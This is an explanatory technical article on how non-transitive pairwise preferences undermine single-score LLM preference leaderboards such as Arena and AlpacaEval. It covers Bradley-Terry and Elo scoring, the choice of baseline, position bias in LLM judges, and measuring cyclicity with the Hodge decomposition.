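# Non-transitive pairwise comparisons and the reliability of model preference leaderboards

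## What a preference leaderboard measures and what one score per model assumes

A preference leaderboard ranks language models by how often judges prefer their answers. A judge, either a person or another language model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. After many comparisons, the operator uses the win counts to give each model one score and ranks the models by score. Developers cite these rankings widely, and designers of cheaper automatic tests check their results against them.

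Giving each model a single score makes sense only if preferences are transitive, meaning that if model A tends to beat model B, and B tends to beat C, then A also tends to beat C. Votes on language models need not be transitive, but the usual calculation ranks the models either way.

### From votes to a table of win rates

The largest voting site opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described its procedure in *Chatbot Arena*. A user types any prompt, and two models answer side by side, with their names hidden until after the vote. The user votes for one answer or presses "tie" or "both are bad". Users who can't decide can keep chatting until they prefer one model. By January 2024, some 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models, and 77% of the conversations were in English.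 The site was later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

Arena still counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous, according to its *FAQ*. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that since March 2026 the site has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into two-model battles, and that these votes have counted towards the ranking since May. They introduced two new biases: users favoured the answer on the left, and a model gained an advantage when its maker had also made the model used earlier in the chat. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them when it computes the scores. Its newer Agent Arena and Alignment Index rely on signals from agents' working sessions, such as retries or unauthorised actions, so they are not preference leaderboards in the sense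 used here.

AlpacaEval, the other main design, uses a machine judge instead of human voters and a fixed baseline instead of an open set of opponents. Every model answers the same set of instructions. The judge, a version of GPT-4, compares each answer with the baseline model's, in random order so that any bias toward the first or second position averages out. The model's rating is its average win rate over all instructions. The baseline was OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in the first version and GPT-4 Turbo in the second, whose judge gives a graded preference between 0 and 1 instead of picking a winner. The second version also adjusts for length, because judges tend to prefer long answers. In the developers' tests, always choosing the longer answer agreed with the human majority 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single human annotator.

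AlpacaEval is attractive because a run costs less than ten dollars and takes a few minutes. Its developers reported a rank correlation of 0.98 with Arena. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) found that correlations had fallen since release for all the automatic benchmarks it compared, and that AlpacaEval's was among those that had fallen most. AlpacaEval's developers advise against using it to decide whether to release a model, partly because it does not measure the risks a model could cause.

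Both designs therefore measure average preference over a particular set of judges and prompts. Accuracy and safety affect the score only to the extent that judges notice and care about them.

The basic measurement in either case is the win rate, the share of comparisons between two models that one of them wins. It depends on how ties are counted. If A wins 42 of 100 votes, loses 28 and ties 30, its win rate is 60% with the ties dropped and 57% with each tie counted as half a win. The choice matters in practice because more than a third of the votes in Arena's 2023–24 data were ties.

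With more than two models, the win rates form a table. In the invented example below, which later calculations will reuse, A beats B in 70% of votes, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 55%. Each row gives one model's win rates.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 45% |
| B | 30% | – | 60% |
| C | 55% | 40% | – |

These three models form a cycle: each beats the next more than half the time, and the last beats the first.

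### The Bradley-Terry model

Most leaderboards that compare many pairs compute their scores with the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and its later formalisation by Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each competitor *i* has a score *s*ᵢ, and the probability that *i* beats *j* depends only on the difference between their scores:

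P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))

The same statement is simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the win rate divided by the loss rate:

ln [P / (1 − P)] = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ

An even match has log-odds of 0. A 70% win rate has odds of 7 to 3 and log-odds of 0.85. Adding the same constant to every score does not change any prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to the other scores on the list.

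The usual way to find the scores is maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the full record of votes most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula. At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so when every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry order is the order of the models' average win rates. The models can be ranked together only if the comparisons link them all, directly or through other models.

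Leaderboards usually publish Bradley-Terry scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. They multiply each score by 400/ln 10, about 174, and add a convenient constant. A 400-point lead then means odds of 10 to 1, or a win rate of 91%, and a 100-point lead means a win rate of 64%. On Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026, the top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 1,527, 7 points ahead of the next, which gives it an expected win rate of 51% against that model. The top fifteen models were within 34 points of each other, so the first should beat the fifteenth in about 55% of votes.

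Fang and colleagues note that the fit is a form of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. This makes it easy to account for other influences on the vote, and Arena does so for the style of the answers, such as length and formatting. A model's score then estimates how it would fare against an opponent whose answer was similar in style, but each model still has only one score. LMArena's open-source code, *Arena-Rank*, lets outsiders run the calculation on the votes that Arena has made public.

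Elo ratings proper are calculated differently. After each game, the original chess method adds *K* × (result − predicted win probability) to a player's rating, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and *K* sets the size of the steps. Recent games therefore count more than old ones. Suppose two models both start at 1,000, with *K* = 32, and win one vote each. The winner of the first vote rises to 1,016 and the loser falls to 984. The leader then loses slightly more points on the second vote than it gained on the first, because its predicted win probability was now above one half. The model that won last finishes 3 points ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same two votes gives the models equal scores.

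Arena first used Elo updating and stabilized the ratings by averaging them over 1,000 random orderings of the votes. In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, gave two reasons for switching to Bradley-Terry. It had the complete record of votes, so it did not need a rule that updates ratings game by game, and most language models, unlike chess players, do not improve or decline after release. The exceptions are models that a company hosts and may change. To satisfy the assumption that a model's strength is fixed, LMSYS began to rate dated versions separately, and two versions of GPT-4 that it had previously pooled scored 1,201 and 1,152.

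Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil write in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (2024) that a score updated after each vote never settles on a fixed value, but can follow a competitor that changes. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that researchers there compared several rating methods and found that Elo rankings depended heavily on the user's settings. They also found that Bradley-Terry rankings could be accurate, but only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons.

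### Log-odds that must add up

If log-odds are differences between scores, they add along any chain of models:

log-odds(A over C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C)

So A's win rate against B and B's win rate against C determine A's predicted win rate against C. In the invented table, the first two are 70% and 60%. Their log-odds, 0.85 and 0.41, add up to about 1.25, which corresponds to a win rate of 78%. (Equivalently, the odds multiply: 7/3 × 3/2 = 7/2.) But in the table, A beats C in only 45% of votes.

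The gap arises because there are fewer free scores than win rates. With *n* models there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own win rate, and in principle these rates could take any values. The scores supply only *n* − 1 free numbers, one per model minus one for the arbitrary constant. Three models therefore have two free numbers for three win rates, while the 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard have 426 free numbers for 90,951 win rates.

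Giving each model a single score makes good use of limited votes. If the 9.2 million votes were spread evenly over all pairs of models, each pair would have about 100, enough to estimate its win rate only to within about ten percentage points. The Bradley-Terry method uses every vote involving a model to estimate its score, so a new model can be ranked without being compared with every other model. However, predictions for pairs with few votes of their own depend on the adding-up rule.

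The invented table breaks the rule, but the model still ranks A, B and C when fitted to it. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the ranking follows average win rate: A has 57.5%, C has 47.5% and B has 45%. On the Elo scale, A leads C by 47 points and C leads B by 12.

| | win rate in the table | win rate from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 58% |
| B over C | 60% | 48% |
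| C over A | 55% | 43% |

The scores give the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. More votes would not fix this, because they would narrow the margins of error around the scores without changing the scores.

Arena gives each model a rank spread, the best and worst places it could hold given the margins of error on all the scores. The spread accounts for having too few votes, but not for the possibility that no single score describes the model. Chiang and colleagues chose margins of error that remain valid even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, but those margins apply to the best-fitting score, which can still mispredict particular pairings.

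### Cycles and milder failures

How much damage a failure does depends on how far the win rates stray from the rule. Keep A's 70% against B and B's 60% against C, and let only A's win rate against C fall:

| A over C | What holds | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | The log-odds add up | Nothing |
| 72% | Every comparison supports the order A, B, C | The scores give the wrong odds |
| 55% | The order A, B, C still has no cycle | The odds are wrong, and rankings against a fixed baseline can differ |
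| 45% | Each model loses to one of the others | No order fits the results |

If A beats C 72% of the time, the ranking is safe, because A beats both of the others, B beats C, and A does better than B against C. These win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that when A beats B and B beats C, A's win rate over C is at least as high as the larger of those two win rates, here 70%. Every set of Bradley-Terry scores implies this condition, as Fang and colleagues explain, but win rates can satisfy it without fitting the scores exactly. The only harm then is that someone who reads the scores as odds will expect A to beat C somewhat more or less often than it does.

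Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found odds errors of this sort in 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 non-tied head-to-head votes, but their results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%. Related models generally showed the same pattern. With unrelated pairs as the baseline, the log-odds of a win between versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted, and those between sizes of one generation were 1.26 times as large. A likely reason is that near-copies share most of their quirks, so votes between them depend on the few details in which they differ, and the better model wins on those more reliably.

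Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard. No model moved by more than 8 Elo points, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. But the pairs with inaccurate odds are the ones a developer looks at to see how much a new version improves on the old one.

When A beats C in 55% of votes, the order A, B, C still agrees with every head-to-head result, so the table satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that no cycles exist. But A now does better against B than against C, even though B beats C. A leaderboard that uses A as its fixed baseline would list C above B, because C wins 45% of votes against A and B wins only 30%. A Bradley-Terry fit to all three pairs, with equal votes per pair, still gives the right order here, but that is not guaranteed. If A beat both B and C in 51% of votes and B beat C in 90%, the fit would rank B first because B has by far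 the highest average win rate, even though A beats both other models.

Below 50%, the results form a cycle, and the win rates no longer determine which model is best. Any ranking of A, B and C puts some model above one that beats it. Such a cycle can arise even when every voter's preferences are consistent, because different groups of voters can prefer different models.

A leaderboard's order then depends on factors unrelated to the models, such as how often each pair was compared. In the invented table, where every pair had the same number of votes, C was 12 points above B. If the win rates stay the same but the A–C pair has only 100 votes while the other two pairs have 1,000 each, B moves into second place, 50 points above C. If one score per model accurately described the votes, changing the number of votes per pair would affect only the margins of error.

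The weighting of votes therefore matters. Arena has long shown some pairs of models more often than others, to collect more votes where the outcome is least certain. Chiang and colleagues compensated by weighting each vote by the inverse of its pair's probability of being shown, so that every pair counted equally. Since July 2025, Arena has used an improved scheme that gives less weight to common types of battle. Equal weighting is a sensible convention, but when the win rates form a cycle, another convention could produce a different order from the same win rates.

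A leaderboard that compares each model only with a fixed baseline, as AlpacaEval does, cannot detect non-transitive preferences. For *n* models, including the baseline, it collects *n* − 1 win rates, and some set of scores always fits these perfectly. Finding a cycle requires comparing the other models with each other as well.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tests for non-transitivity among 20 models on AlpacaEval's instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. It distinguishes "hard" non-transitivity, meaning cycles, from "soft" non-transitivity, in which the win rates don't match what the other pairs imply. When the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, the average win rates contained no cycles, but soft failures remained. When it saw each pair once, in random order, a few cycles appeared. In the invented table, A loses to C even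 though the earlier results implied that A would win 78% of the time. That cycle is far stronger than any reported between real language models. Its size makes the differences between rating methods easy to see, but it doesn't show how often those differences matter.

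## Choosing the opponents and the judge

A leaderboard's operator must choose which models to compare and who will judge them before collecting votes. When a single score per model can't account for the win rates, the choice of opponents can change the ranking, and a machine judge can introduce more cycles.

### Three ways to pair the models

The design that needs the fewest comparisons pairs every model with one fixed baseline, so each new model adds only one pairing, repeated over all the prompts. Ranking models this way assumes that a model with a higher win rate against the baseline would also do better against the other models.

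A round robin, in which every model meets every other, takes far more comparisons. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ran one with 22 models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 750 prompts. It took 173,250 comparisons per judge, against about 16,500 for a single baseline. The extra comparisons produce a complete table, in which any cycles are visible. Ranking models by their averages in that table still gives every opponent equal weight, which is not entirely neutral because entering several near-copies of one model changes every model's average.

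Public voting sites sample unevenly, so some pairs get thousands of votes and others few or none. This design needs only the votes the site can collect, but it relies most heavily on additivity, the rule that the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C.

In the invented table, A beats B in 70% of votes, B beats C in 60% and C beats A in 55%. The three designs rank the same models as follows, with each baseline scoring 50% against itself:

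| Design | Order | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline A | C, A, B | 55%, 50%, 30% |
| Baseline B | A, B, C | 70%, 50%, 40% |
| Baseline C | B, C, A | 60%, 50%, 45% |
| Round robin, equal votes, Bradley-Terry | A, C, B | A leads C by 47 Elo points, C leads B by 12 |
| Ten times as many votes on A–C, Bradley-Terry | C, A, B | C leads A by 23 Elo points, A leads B by 23 |

Each model tops one of the baseline rankings and comes last in another, so all three developers could cite a leaderboard that their model leads. The last two rows differ only in how often A met C. More A–C votes give C's narrow win over A more weight relative to A's large win over B. A and C tie when their pair has exactly three times as many votes as each of the other pairs. For example, with 300 votes on A–C and 100 on each other pair, both models win 205 of their 400 votes.

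### Why scores depend on who plays whom

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, proved that final Elo ratings depend on how often each pair of players meets, unless the log-odds add up exactly. They considered an endless series of games in which each pair meets with a fixed probability and each player wins at a fixed rate against each opponent. Elo ratings keep changing in such a series, so Hamilton and colleagues define the final ratings as those at which the average change from the next game is zero. They show that exactly one such set of ratings exists, as long as the games link all the players, and that it matches the Bradley-Terry fit.

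The proof uses schedules that connect *n* players with only *n* − 1 pairs, the fewest possible. Such a schedule has no loops, so exactly one route connects any two players. The ratings then match every observed win rate exactly, and the rating gap between two players is the sum of the log-odds along the route between them. If log-odds are not additive, some pair of players has two possible routes with different sums. A schedule containing one route and a schedule containing the other then give that pair different rating gaps.

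Without the A–C votes, the invented table connects A and C only through B. Adding the log-odds of 0.85 and 0.41 then places A 218 Elo points above C. If the B–C votes are missing instead, the direct A–C result places A 35 points below C. Any schedule that includes all three pairs gives a gap between these two values. A fixed-baseline leaderboard is also a sparse schedule, since it connects models only through the baseline.

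The scores can change with the schedule even without a cycle. If A beat C in 72% of votes, its lead over C could lie anywhere from 164 to 218 points, although the order A, B, C would stay the same under every schedule. The theorem also covers only fixed schedules. Many rating systems match players with similar scores, so the ratings and the schedule influence each other. Hamilton and colleagues offer this as the reason ratings under such matchmaking sometimes fail to settle.

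### What happened when the baseline changed

Xu and colleagues measured the effect on real models. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare all 190 pairs of their 20 models on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, and used GPT-3.5-Turbo as a second, weaker judge on selected groups of three models. Both judges date from 2023 and are several generations old. For each comparison, Xu and colleagues recorded the probability that the judge assigned to each choice, rather than just the winner. They averaged this probability over both orders in which the judge could see the two answers, with two calls for each order.

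They used two measures of non-transitivity on single prompts. PNT, the percentage of non-transitive cases, is the share of prompts on which the verdicts about three models fit no single order. A win probability between 0.475 and 0.525 counts as a tie, so each comparison has three possible outcomes and the three verdicts can combine in 27 ways. Of these combinations, 14 are non-transitive, but only two are cycles. The other 12 involve ties, as when A ties with B and B ties with C, yet A beats C.

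Soft non-transitivity deviation (SNTD) uses the win probabilities themselves. For each pair in a triple of models, adding the log-odds of the other two pairs gives an implied win probability. SNTD measures the distance between the implied and actual probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they agree, and averages the three distances.

The table gives the PNT for triples with different gaps in strength, first with near-even verdicts counted as ties and then without the tie band. Without the band, essentially all the non-transitive triples are cycles.

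| Gaps between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, ties counted | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, ties counted | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, large | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Large, small | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Small, large | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Small, small | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when all three models being compared were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were non-transitive on 21% to 23%, regardless of the gaps between models. Most of these cases come from ties, and without the tie band GPT-3.5-Turbo looks about as consistent as GPT-4-Turbo. Their SNTD still differs, at 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

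The average win rates from GPT-4-Turbo's judgments contained no cycles, but the ranking still depended on the baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings had 61% of the models in the same place.

Both results can hold because a cycle concerns who beats whom, while a baseline ranking depends on margins against a third model. In their example, GPT-4-Turbo, here as a contestant, has a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o. GPT-4o has a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4-Turbo has 0.72, although two evenly matched models should do equally well against Opus. This is not a cycle, because the two OpenAI models draw and both beat Opus. But they tie when GPT-4o is the baseline, whereas GPT-4-Turbo leads by four percentage points when Opus is the baseline, and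 a third model with a win rate of 0.70 against Opus would rank between them. The published rankings also disagree about this pair. AlpacaEval, before its adjustment for length, puts GPT-4o just ahead, with a win rate of 51.3% against the GPT-4-Turbo baseline, while the round robin puts it 12 Elo points behind.

Keeping exactly the same place in 20 rankings is a demanding test, since one swap moves two models. The underlying failures of transitivity were small. SNTD, calculated from average win rates, was 0.0004 across all triples, compared with about 0.06 for the invented table, which is more than a hundred times as high. With a single call per pair in random order, SNTD rose to 0.00054 and a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

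A round robin brought the ranking somewhat closer to Arena's. With the length adjustment, the Spearman correlation, which compares places, rose from 95.0% to 96.4%, and the Kendall correlation, which compares the order of every pair of models, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. AlpacaEval ordered about 17 of the 190 pairs differently from Arena, and the round robin about 13. Without the length adjustment, the Spearman correlation rose from 81.4% to 85.4% and the Kendall from 63.2% to 68.4%. Correcting for length mattered much more than changing the opponents. The round robin also used ten times as many comparisons to match Arena on only about four more pairs, and Arena's order is itself only based on preferences.

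To save money, Xu and colleagues proposed the SWIM tournament (Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking). A new model is first compared with a random opponent to get a provisional Bradley-Terry score. It is then repeatedly paired with the model closest in score that it has not yet played, and the scores are refitted after each pairing. The number of opponents grows with the logarithm of the number of models, so the twentieth model needs 5 opponents instead of 19, and a newcomer to a leaderboard of 427 models would need 9. Ranking 20 models from scratch takes 65 pairings, compared with 190 for a round robin and 19 for comparisons against a single baseline. SWIM's correlation with Arena was almost the same as the round robin's. However, SWIM concentrates on close pairs, where the judge is least consistent, and its schedule depends on the scores it is estimating.

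A poorly chosen baseline can make a ranking less accurate even when preferences are transitive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried each of their 22 models as the baseline, with five judges. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B as the baseline, the ranking differed from the full round-robin ranking on about 5 of 231 pairs of models. With OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, as the baseline, it differed on about 21. This happened because o3 beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts gave no information about how the other models compared with each other. Very weak baselines have the opposite problem, because every other model beats them on too many prompts.

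The choice of baseline also affects how many prompts a comparison needs. If one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them, detecting the difference takes 617 such prompts. With o3 as the baseline, that means 1,372 prompts in total, nearly twice as many as Arena-Hard contains. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge, and they recommend using a mid-ranking model when a baseline is unavoidable. So changes in rank between baselines, including those that Xu and colleagues counted, are not all evidence of non-transitivity.

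### Position bias

A machine judge often prefers an answer because it is shown first or second. This position bias can produce cycles even when the judge has no preference among the models. If a judge always picks the first answer and the order is random for each comparison, either model in a pair is equally likely to win. The three comparisons among three models then have eight equally likely outcomes, two of which are cycles, so on any given prompt a quarter of all triples will be cyclic on average.

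Showing each pair in both orders turns all these verdicts into ties, and the cycles disappear. A judge with a milder bias may tie A with B and B with C, because each difference is too small to outweigh the bias, but still prefer A to C in both orders. *TrustJudge* (2025) classes such cases as "inequality inconsistency", separately from circular preferences. They aren't necessarily mistakes, because a person can miss two small differences and still notice the combined difference.

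Xu and colleagues checked whether all three verdicts on each prompt stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, more than 96% of prompts failed this test. With GPT-4-Turbo judging the three closest models, 217 of the 805 prompts passed, and only one of those was non-transitive, compared with 67 of the 588 that failed. Xu and colleagues conclude that both position bias and the judge's own criteria, which may shift from pair to pair, cause non-transitivity. The results for these three models clearly link non-transitivity to position bias, but only one prompt supports the second cause.

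### What reduces cycles made by the judge

The simplest remedy is to judge each pair of answers in both orders and average the results. Compared with a random order, this cut non-transitive cases by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger judge, with the smallest reduction when the three models were close. It slightly increased them for GPT-3.5-Turbo. That judge's preferences mostly reflected position bias, so averaging the two orders produced many ties, and inconsistent ties count as non-transitive.

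Xu and colleagues also varied the instructions to GPT-4-Turbo for the three closest models:

| Instruction to the judge | Prompts with all verdicts stable under swapping | Non-transitive prompts, ties counted | Non-transitive prompts, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better answer | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Use a checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Explain first | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Explain first, with a checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
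| Explain first, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Explain first, with a checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

The checklist, a set of yes-or-no questions that GPT-4-Turbo wrote for each prompt, barely helped. Asking for an explanation before the verdict reduced position bias but more than doubled the number of non-transitive prompts. Letting the judge declare ties made position bias worse. It also roughly doubled the number of non-transitive prompts again when there was no tie band, but with the band the number fell slightly, from 153 to 144.

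Later work found more benefit from reasoning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tests, without human labels, whether judges' verdicts are stable and whether they form an order. It reports that deeper reasoning, panels of judges and special training all improved consistency. Explicit criteria also helped, because judges otherwise apply different standards to different pairs. This result and the earlier one can both be right, because a short explanation from a 2023 model is a different treatment from the longer reasoning of newer models.

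Several judges can also vote together. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first measured how often cycles occur in larger sets of answers. GPT-4o compared ten answers to each problem, and its preferences contained a cycle for 64% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 38% of the mathematics problems in MATH. Rates this high can arise even when few triples are cyclic. Ten answers form 120 triples, and if each had an independent 1% chance of being cyclic, about 70% of problems would contain a cycle.

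Their method, GED (also called PGED), pools the judges' preferences by adding them up for each pair. It then breaks every cycle by deleting preferences with as little total weight as possible, using an approximation because the exact problem is too slow to solve for large sets. It ranks each answer by the number of others it beats directly or through a chain of preferences. When Hu and colleagues ranked models this way, the average correlation with the reference order was 72.5%. It fell to 70.7% without the deletion step and to 67.3% without pooling the preferences first, so most of the benefit came from pooling.

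Hu and colleagues also prove that the chance of missing the true order shrinks exponentially as judges are added, provided that the judges err independently and each is right more than half the time about any true preference. Independence is a strong assumption for language models that share training data and biases. The proof also assumes that a true order exists. If a cycle reflects real differences in what the models do well, deleting its weakest link only hides the cycle. *Who can we trust?* (2026) takes a related approach that gives more weight to judges with higher estimated reliability.

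Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, intervened earlier by cleaning the data used to train smaller judges. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare 14 models' answers to each training prompt, then looked for groups of answers in which the preferences formed a cycle. Within each group, they ranked the answers by wins and discarded every comparison that contradicted the ranking, which removed about a fifth of the data.

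A small Qwen judge trained on the remaining data had a non-transitivity rate of 50.5% on answers from seven other models, down from 64.3% with the full data. Discarding a random fifth of the data gave no comparable improvement. Qwen2.5-Max itself had a rate of 68%. The rates are high because they count answers in cycles rather than cyclic triples, and one reversed verdict between the best and worst answers can put every answer ranked between them in the same cycle. As in the earlier experiment, allowing ties gave worse results.

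Yet the cleaned judge agreed with human majorities only slightly more often, 67.1% of the time against 66.5%. A judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly transitive, even if people often preferred the shorter one.

### Judges of 2026

Newer judges still show position bias, though its size now varies widely between them. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of answers with expert human verdicts. They showed each judge every pair in both orders and measured how far its rate of choosing one position departed from 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 was off by 0.4 percentage points, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.8, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Repeating the same question does not reveal this bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both reproduced their own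 verdicts almost perfectly while leaning more than 10 points towards one position.

Position bias depends as much on the task as on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), where the judges compared summaries, its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs, and in 794 of those it picked the second summary both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was nearly neutral on the same material. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that when the judge had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of verdicts. In *mimeo* (2026), where the judges could also call a tie, the two orders gave the same verdict in 54% to 88% of pairs for Claude Opus 5 and 54% to 79% for a version of GPT-5.6, depending on the question.

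However, unstable verdicts no longer seem to produce many cycles. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small judges, including GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, compare school texts and student essays in both orders. The rate of strict cycles was 0.0% for every judge. Between 4% and 29% of triples were non-transitive, nearly all because of ties between close texts.

Brocai and Becker argue that such inconsistencies are a poor guide to the quality of the final ranking. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reversed verdict between texts of nearly equal quality does almost no harm and tends to average out, whereas one between very unequal texts is strong evidence of error. Their results fit this argument. Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict after a swap on only 22% of the school texts and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet their rankings correlated about equally well with the teachers', at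 0.68 and 0.69. Across all judges and both sets of texts, consistency on the most unequal pairs strongly predicted accuracy, while consistency on close pairs barely predicted it.

The argument is less reassuring at the top of a leaderboard, as Brocai and Becker acknowledge. Their texts ranged from very good to very poor, while the top models on Arena are almost level. The order there depends on comparisons between closely matched models, and if the judge cannot tell them apart, the ranking reflects chance or whatever bias remains after the swap.

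## Measuring how much of a results table is cyclic

A few votes can decide whether a table contains a cycle, since a win rate that slips from 50.1% to 49.9% may be enough to create one. The Hodge decomposition instead measures how much of the table is cyclic. It splits the log-odds into a part that one score per model explains and a part that no set of scores can explain. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) brought the method from geometry to ranking in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. They argued that a ranking needs a "certificate of reliability" and proposed the size of the unexplained part as that certificate.

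### From win rates to a cyclic share

If every pair of models has met, the calculation takes four steps:

1. Convert each win rate to log-odds.
2. Average each model's row of log-odds, counting its result against itself as 0. These averages are the scores.
3. From the log-odds for each pair, subtract the difference between the two scores. What remains is the cyclic part.
4. Add up the squares of the cyclic parts and divide by the sum of the squared log-odds. The result is the cyclic share, which Jiang and colleagues call the cyclicity ratio.

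In the invented table, A beats B in 70% of votes, B beats C in 60% and C beats A in 55%. A's score is (0.847 − 0.201)/3 = 0.215, B's is (0.405 − 0.847)/3 = −0.147 and C's is (0.201 − 0.405)/3 = −0.068. Up to rounding, the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Log-odds | Score difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.847 | 0.363 | 0.484 |
| B over C | 0.405 | −0.079 | 0.484 |
| C over A | 0.201 | −0.284 | 0.484 |

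The squared log-odds add up to 0.92 and the squared cyclic parts to 0.70, so the cyclic share is about 76%. On the Elo scale, the cyclic part is 84 points in each pairing, more than any gap between the scores. In the B–C and C–A pairings, it also has the opposite sign to the score difference, so the higher-scored model loses.

Row averages are the least-squares scores, meaning that no other scores leave a smaller sum of squared leftovers. With these scores, each model's leftovers add up to zero. A, for example, is 0.484 up against B and 0.484 down against C. Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020), in *The Network HHD*, call a table with this property "favorite free" because no model does better than even on average. The property also means that the sums of squares for the two parts add up to the total (0.22 + 0.70 = 0.92), so the cyclic part can be read as a share of it.

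These scores differ slightly from the maximum-likelihood Bradley-Terry scores. They put A 49 Elo points ahead of C and C 14 ahead of B, while maximum likelihood gives 47 and 12. Row averages match each model's average log-odds, whereas maximum likelihood matches its average win rate. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only when the log-odds are additive, so that the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C equal those of A beating C.

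### The curl of a triple

The curl is the sum of the log-odds around a loop of three models:

curl(A, B, C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) + log-odds(C over A)

In the invented table, the log-odds around the loop add up to 0.847 + 0.405 + 0.201 = 1.45. Multiplying win rates gives the same number. The chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in three separate votes is 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.55, or 23.1%. The chance of the three opposite results is 5.4%. The first outcome is 4.3 times as likely, and the natural logarithm of 4.3 is 1.45. Strang and colleagues compare a table in which every such ratio is 1 to a currency market where nobody can profit by trading through several currencies and back to the first.

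In a table of *n* models, the cyclic part of each pair is the sum of the curls of all the triples that contain the pair, divided by *n*. With three models, there is only one triple, so the cyclic part is a third of its curl.

One score per model fits a complete table exactly if and only if every curl is zero. If the log-odds are score differences, the curl of any triple is (*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ) + (*s*ⱼ − *s*ₖ) + (*s*ₖ − *s*ᵢ), which is zero. Conversely, suppose that every curl is zero. Give one model, say A, a score of 0, and give every other model its log-odds over A as its score. For any two other models *i* and *j*, the curl of their triple with A is zero, so

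log-odds(*i* over *j*) = log-odds(*i* over A) − log-odds(*j* over A) = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ

The proof uses only triples that contain A, so for 20 models it is enough to check 171 curls instead of all 1,140.

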